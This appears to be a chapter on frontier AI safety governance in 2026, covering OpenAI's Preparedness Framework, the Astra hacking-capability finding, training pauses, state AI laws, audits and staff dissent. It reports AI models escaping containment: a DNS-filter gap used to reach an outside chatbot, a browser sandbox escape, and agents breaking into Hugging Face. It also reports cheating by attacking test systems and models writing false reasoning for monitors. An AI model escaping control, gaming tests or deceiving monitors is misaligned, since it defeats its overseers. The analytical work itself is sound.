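Less than six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI had to decide how to apply a similar one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a model with certain extreme abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached that level in hacking, and it slowed its work. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown was due to the framework and how much to the accident.

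### Which dangers the framework covers

OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. Version 2 deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
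2. OpenAI can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. People could not have done the same harm with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or nobody could undo it.

Three kinds of ability currently qualify, and each has two capability thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
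| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

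Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for that level.

The second criterion leaves out dangers that nobody can yet measure. OpenAI puts some of these in a separate research group with less strict requirements. The group includes long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) and the ability to undermine safeguards. The criterion is sensible, because a threshold is of little use if no test can show when a model has crossed it. But a danger can be real before anyone can measure it, as it was when Boisjoly could not quantify the risk of a cold launch.

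OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get better performance from the model. A low score on a hacking test therefore doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

### Who decides

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can reject the group's advice or act without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

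*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) examines what the framework allows, encourages and demands. It finds that OpenAI committed to evaluating only a small minority of the AI risks in a catalogue compiled at MIT, and that the framework allows the chief executive to release a system with very dangerous abilities.

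The paper's title fairly describes the framework's wording, since OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains. The board's power to intervene is a check only if the board learns enough to use it. A policy that guarantees nothing can still influence people who intend to follow it, so we can't predict what OpenAI will do from the wording alone.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

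On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because OpenAI needs evidence about competitors before it can relax, whereas Anthropic needs such evidence before it has to delay. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions do not apply to that judgement. A competitor's release could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI invoking the clause.

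### The February 2026 dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required, and argued that this also broke California law. (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

The dispute was about one table. Its column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for any large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking. The neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It said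 it had complied with the law.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, because the requirements column has no exception for models without long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the reason for the rule, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to escape control. But OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as an ability it could not yet measure rigorously. Its reading therefore made an important safeguard depend on an uncertain measurement, and OpenAI resolved that uncertainty in favour of release.

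### The Astra finding

Six months later, OpenAI responded to uncertainty in the opposite way. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

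Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) added that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) linked the two-week pause only to the incident.

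By then OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the host computer.

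OpenAI nevertheless judged Astra safe enough to release. It refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, gave agents very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI did not give the number of runs, and even zero attempts in 100 runs would be consistent with a true rate of 3%. A model that recognizes that it is being tested may also behave differently elsewhere.

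Besides relying on refusals, OpenAI added monitors that can stop unauthorized actions and at first restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It accepted more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the new checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

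### Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It continued some training and testing under the stricter controls, although its framework says to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

There are reasonable defences of this. In early August OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, and the framework requires extra safeguards, not a halt, for a model that is only forecast to reach that level. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had described the safeguards it was using. The instruction does not require OpenAI to publish a standard first.

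But version 2 contains no standard for Critical safeguards, and in it OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It then designated Astra Critical while the update was still under way. OpenAI was therefore deciding how much protection was enough while preparing to release the model, which an if-then commitment is supposed to prevent. Thiokol's engineers were in the same position when they proposed their 53°F limit the night before a launch.

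### The second pause

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 20 September an internal research model got out of its training environment again. The model was working on a research question and tried to reach a search engine directly but failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot.

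The harm was trivial, but the response also failed to stop the run promptly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

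In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had replaced regular safety drills with continuous testing of its safeguards. That may have been a good change in general, but a drill is an obvious way to learn whether an automatic shutdown works.

OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October but kept its public products running. The escape had happened even though OpenAI's training already penalized such behaviour. The company abandoned the training run that had produced the escape and planned to start again with more work on alignment. It called the event less serious than the earlier ones and did not rule out more pauses.

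The escape was a near miss in the strict sense, and OpenAI treated it as evidence of danger. NASA's reviewers had often treated burnt O-rings that held as evidence of safety. But the escape also embarrassed OpenAI. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. The Senate was already investigating that incident. A first near miss at a company under no outside scrutiny would be a harder test of whether companies treat near misses as evidence of danger.

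### What the pauses cost

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though they covered different work, some of which stayed on hold longer. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a dollar figure.

The 20% estimate for monitoring is more exact, but it applies only to the models being monitored. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates it as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing. If monitored work used half of that computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Constantin also reports a simpler reason nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

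OpenAI has since proposed that it and its competitors adopt common limits, which no lab would pass without showing that its safeguards worked. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company made the proposal on 30 November and wrote that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It did not say where the first limit should be or what evidence would be enough. Common limits would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing alone, but they cannot stop any lab until the first one is set.

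### Safety cases and the November measures

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a change in the burden of proof. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

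If OpenAI applied this strictly, a researcher who wanted to continue would have to argue that it was safe, even if a colleague had only a vague worry and no proof. But the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. The reliability of a safety case also depends on who reviews it. Boeing had extensive paperwork on the 737 MAX, and its own employees approved much of it.

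In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new containment. The company had moved training offline and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The reported attacks included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Deliberately looking for such weaknesses is much safer than waiting for them to surface during a training run, though it cannot show that none are left.

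OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* brought the measures together on 18 November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the three stages a model now passes through, with a safety review before each move.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
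| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organizations | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the models stop too, which is a sound design because a fault then causes a delay instead of removing the protection.

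The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. Control Room therefore directly addresses the failure in September, when the alarm and the human response were quick but the shutdown was slow. It would have made little difference to the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Another new rule matters more for that kind of error, because the system now halts the work automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet.

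日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will also investigate every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This should make it harder to treat a near miss as a success, although the company still makes the final decision on disclosure.

### What the framework required and what followed the accidents

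| Action in 2026 | Requirement in version 2 | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter security for Astra | Extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach Critical | Test results |
| Two-week training pause | A halt only for Critical models without specified safeguards | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | A review if safeguards do not work as expected | The DNS escape |
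| Offline training and the 35-second halt | No specific requirement | Both escapes |

The framework clearly affected Astra. OpenAI had defined a dangerous level of hacking ability, tested for it and acted on the result before Astra had caused any known harm. Similarly, in June 2025 it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology, without an accident prompting it. Both cases are evidence that setting a threshold in advance can lead an organization to act on a warning.

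Most of the broader changes followed accidents, and the framework probably would not have led to them. Its thresholds are based on what a model can do, and its tests mainly cover models that OpenAI plans to deploy. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI rated Sol as High, which is below Critical, the level that requires safeguards throughout development. A model can therefore stay below Critical and still break out of a poorly isolated test.

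OpenAI accepted in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise that framework. In late September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. It appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

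Until the revision appears, many of the new protections exist only in blog posts. OpenAI could drop one without amending its main safety policy, and an employee who objected would have no clause in that policy to cite.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

METR points out in its comparison of safety policies that they differ in substance as well as wording. Google DeepMind added a form of safety case to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. It reviews such a case before publicly releasing any model that reaches one of its capability thresholds, and it extended the review to large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI proposed safety cases a year later, after two escapes, but its proposal goes further in one respect by applying while a model is still in training.

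Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could cause severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier because it did not fit the five criteria. The two companies are closer on competition. Google DeepMind recommends some protections for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

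## Laws, audits and staff dissent as outside checks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own safety framework and can change it. If a lab's leaders have reasons to discount a warning, the warning may have no effect until it reaches someone who does not share those reasons, such as a regulator, an auditor or the public. Three American states and the European Union have begun to create legal channels for warnings to reach people outside the labs. Some lab employees have used an older method and resigned publicly.

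### Three state laws and a European code

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists what the framework must cover, including internal governance, incident response and the security of unreleased models. Before releasing a model, these developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

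New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Airia, a software company, said the bill passed in May also had a 72-hour deadline. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits.

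Since August 2025, Europe's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter requires signatories to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | What the lab must live up to |
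|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | Its own published framework |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | Its own published framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Its own published framework, with a yearly audit |
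| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | A general duty to reduce severe risks, with limits the lab proposes |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The European maximum for such a lab would be $1.5 billion. California's bill originally had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

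### A lab's own promises as the legal standard

The state laws make it illegal for a lab to break its published framework, which gives the promises in it more force than they had in 2023. But a lab that writes a weak framework and follows it has obeyed the law. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken a strong framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not require Anthropic to keep that promise.

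A law that requires labs to follow their own safety frameworks may discourage them from making promises, because each added promise is another way to break the law. Vague wording also helps a lab defend itself. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the dispute depended on what one table in OpenAI's framework meant.

New York nearly set a standard of its own. A bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law leaves out that ban. There was a reasonable argument for dropping it, since there is no agreed test for unreasonable risk and a company could not have known in advance whether a release was legal. Published frameworks at least let outsiders compare labs while researchers work on better tests.

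The European approach goes further. Signatories of the code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and not proceed with a model that exceeds it. The lab proposes the limit, but the European Commission can object that it is too lax, because the AI Act requires labs to reduce the risk, not merely to follow a policy. The effect will depend on whether the Commission is willing to challenge a lab's judgement about its own model.

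### Near misses and incident reports

A reporting law can stop a lab from withholding a warning only if the law covers that warning. SB 53 mostly covers harm that has already happened. Amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Under the final text, for example, a developer must report losing control of a model if this kills or injures someone. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes reportable incidents more broadly, as including behaviour that materially risks death or serious injury.

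The one important exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident might qualify, depending on how regulators read those conditions. The escape of September 2026, in which a model sent a question to an outside chatbot, probably would not, so a lab could legally keep a similar near miss from the state.

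SB 53 gives the state some information before an accident. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The text published by the California Legislature exempts these summaries, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from public records requests. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, the state must publish anonymized incident reports every year from 2027. Secrecy may make labs more candid, but it could also leave outside researchers waiting many months to learn of a new kind of failure.

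### Two tools from aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American aviation accidents, including the door-plug accident, and is separate from the FAA, which regulates the industry. The board can demand evidence, and it criticized the FAA as well as Boeing. It cannot fine anyone or write rules, but the Department of Transportation must answer its recommendations within 90 days. By law, its conclusions about cause cannot be used in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can concentrate on prevention.

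AI has no equivalent. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI let them. In *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026), the president of an advocacy group objects that OpenAI controlled the investigation's timing and scope. He wants laws that require labs to report incidents in internal training and testing and to preserve the records. Aircraft must similarly carry protected flight recorders so that records survive a crash. OpenAI's July repair erased its agents' message board, though investigators still recovered a great deal.

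The second tool collects reports of hazards that have not caused a crash. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to TWA's pilots.

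Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. People can therefore describe an ordinary error without accusing anyone or risking their licence.

The labs could have used something similar in 2026, when models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered outside systems during tests run by Irregular. But a lab can only report what it has noticed, and Anthropic did not find its April incidents until late July. Anonymity would also be harder to provide. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, while METR counted only twelve companies with a frontier safety framework, so a reader could often guess which company had written a report.

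Reports also don't guarantee action. In November 2018, American pilots complained about the 737 MAX through NASA's reporting system, and one captain called its manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The FAA let the aircraft keep flying for another four months.

### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor could look for problems without waiting for a lab to report them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. They describe four levels of assurance, or degrees of confidence that an audit can justify.

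| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters switched off; company statements | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; incident records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
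| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant safety communications; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, in the near term, for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. The costs are very uncertain, but even the highest is small compared with the revenue of any company these laws cover.

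They also warn that an auditor might correctly find that a lab's public model is well protected but reach the wrong conclusion about the company by never looking at a riskier research model. A level 1 audit of ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. A level 2 auditor would have had incident records and could have interviewed staff, and so would have had a fair chance of connecting the May observation with the June alert, provided the audit included internal tests.

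Audits can also go out of date quickly, because labs constantly change their models and filters. An annual audit completed in April would have provided little reassurance about OpenAI's tests in July. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change, and serious incidents to trigger new reviews.

A lab that chooses and pays its auditor also gives the auditor a reason not to upset it, much as Boeing's employees had when they checked aircraft for the FAA. The proposal includes standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and labs, and a body to oversee the auditors. At the third level, someone other than the lab would have to pay for the audit. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits, but that does not weaken their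 point about access.

The Illinois audits will be narrower than this proposal. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as checks of a developer's compliance, whereas Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare a lab with industry best practice. The difference matters because compliance checks can miss hazards, as when FAA reviewers found no violations at Boeing shortly before the second 737 MAX crash. Still, requiring independent verification seems to be a real change, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says, because the other state laws rely largely on what developers write about themselves.

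Labs may also admit outsiders voluntarily. In September 2026, according to Carson, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'. A lab would find it hard to accidentally mislead an auditor with that much access, but it can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become inconvenient.

### The resignations and firings of autumn 2026

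Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 7 September that he had left Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they did not trust any rival to be as careful.

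Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

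A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, five times the yearly chance of the earthquake that TEPCO set aside for further study. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not based on a fault model or flight record. The typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Nolan, gave a similar 5% to 10% on related questions, so the figure does not show that Hubinger had seen something alarming inside Anthropic that outsiders had not.

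David Robinson's departure from OpenAI became public at the start of October. He had led transparency work on the safety team and was the main drafter of the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" but that this approach no longer worked. He wanted labs to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear plants, so that one mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

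Robinson's criticism is especially credible because he knew what the framework required. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and blamed how quickly OpenAI moved from one launch to the next. A framework that mainly sets thresholds does little to relieve this production pressure.

The following week OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. The three feared that the firings had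 made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information and still enforce its confidentiality rules selectively. Either way, staff who saw colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with an outside investigator might reasonably say less to the next one. This matters for the second level of audit, which depends on staff interviews.

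### The Axios report of 24 November

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models.

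Employees also told Axios that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with the danger. This seems to conflict with Marks's impression that senior staff worry most, but both could be true, since an executive can fear a technology and still misjudge a particular release.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Some employees were debating whether to keep the best models inside the companies, and Anthropic's reply is a good objection to that idea. It also shows a weakness in any law that concentrates on public releases.

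### Legal protection for staff

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter. Anthropic already had an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its policy. Illinois will add its own confidential channels and protections in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

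California's SB 53 protection has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on training methods, might not qualify. It protects reports to state or federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. If OpenAI did fire Korbak for what he told METR, the law would probably not have protected him.

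Ed Pierson at Boeing and Roger Boisjoly at Thiokol both warned their managers before anyone died. They needed someone with authority to act on their warnings, which protection from retaliation alone would not have given them.

### What a departure can prove

A public resignation shows that an employee took a danger seriously enough to give up a job over it. It also puts the warning on record, so the company cannot later claim nobody raised it. It does not show what the company's leaders knew or whether they weighed it properly, and the employee may have seen only part of the evidence.

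Large companies will have some protest resignations even if they handle risk well. Suppose a careful lab has 5,000 employees and one in 1,000 resigns in protest each year. The lab should expect about five protest resignations a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A single resignation would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the lab was careful. A sharp rise would be stronger evidence, although public attention can encourage others to speak out even if the danger hasn't changed. Silence is weak evidence of safety, because employees with valuable shares or strict confidentiality agreements have reasons to stay quiet.

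Because the accounts are anonymous, readers also can't tell whether the two dozen sources saw separate problems or heard about the same few tests. Mills shows that some employees at both companies had serious doubts, but not what share of employees did.

The most useful dissent is specific enough for someone else to check. Boisjoly's July 1985 memo named a joint, a way it could fail and a remedy, so the Challenger commission could compare it with the damage reports. Coxon and Robinson mostly criticized the general conduct of their companies, so an investigator would have less to test. Korbak's claim is much easier to check, because OpenAI and METR should both have records of what he told METR.

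## How far AI labs resemble NASA, TEPCO and Boeing

Managers at NASA, TEPCO and Boeing thought their hazards were very unlikely to cause a disaster. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, which is not a low probability. This complicates any comparison between AI labs and those organizations. Either the labs are running a far larger risk, or Hubinger's estimate is a different kind of probability from a rocket's failure rate.

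### Estimates of catastrophe

People in the field call such an estimate "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Scribner (2026) collected several for Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Others appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a psychologist's essay against such fears.

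| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Doom, undefined |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Doom, undefined |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Doom, undefined |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | 20–33% | Human extinction, no date |
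| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Doom, undefined |

TEPCO's engineers could say how deep the water would be beside Unit 4, but the hazard from AI is less clearly defined. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Marks, Hubinger's colleague, on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asks which outcomes could be similarly bad and objects that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard.

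Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

A survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland is more systematic. Scribner's chart of the results shows the estimated chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The estimates range from 12.8% for false information to 21% for cyberattacks and weapons and 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. Spread over six years, 21.5% is about 4% a year, or 20 times the yearly chance of the earthquake that TEPCO set aside for study. But a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction, and these figures are still averages of people's guesses.

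### Proceeding with a high number

Structural engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over 50 years is below 1 in 100,000, according to If Anyone Builds It. The low end of Amodei's range, 10%, is 10,000 times higher. NASA's managers also quoted 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle. Vaughan's account of Challenger does not fit what some lab leaders say in public, because an executive who puts the risk at 10% can't claim, as NASA's managers could, to have believed the technology was safe.

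A high estimate does not by itself show that a leader is discounting the danger. Amodei's figure is for AI as a whole, whereas NASA's was for its own launch. If Anthropic's work lowers the overall risk, as the company claims in its marginal-risk argument, a high estimate is a reason to continue. Musk's reasoning is weaker. He said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would "rather be a participant". That explains why staying out might achieve little, but not why taking part would make anyone safer.

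Large benefits could also justify some risk, and Amodei has stressed the 75% to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". But a 10% chance of killing more than 8 billion people is an expected loss of over 800 million lives. Almost none of the people at risk had a say in the decision, which creates the same moral hazard as the riverside power plant on a much larger scale.

Some of those who quote these numbers may not really believe them. The book's supplement suggests that many executives accept the arguments in the abstract without imagining the deaths, and notes that they talk about the risk without horror. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, says by contrast that executives express fears in private that they tone down in the press. VandeHei and Allen spoke to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly worried.

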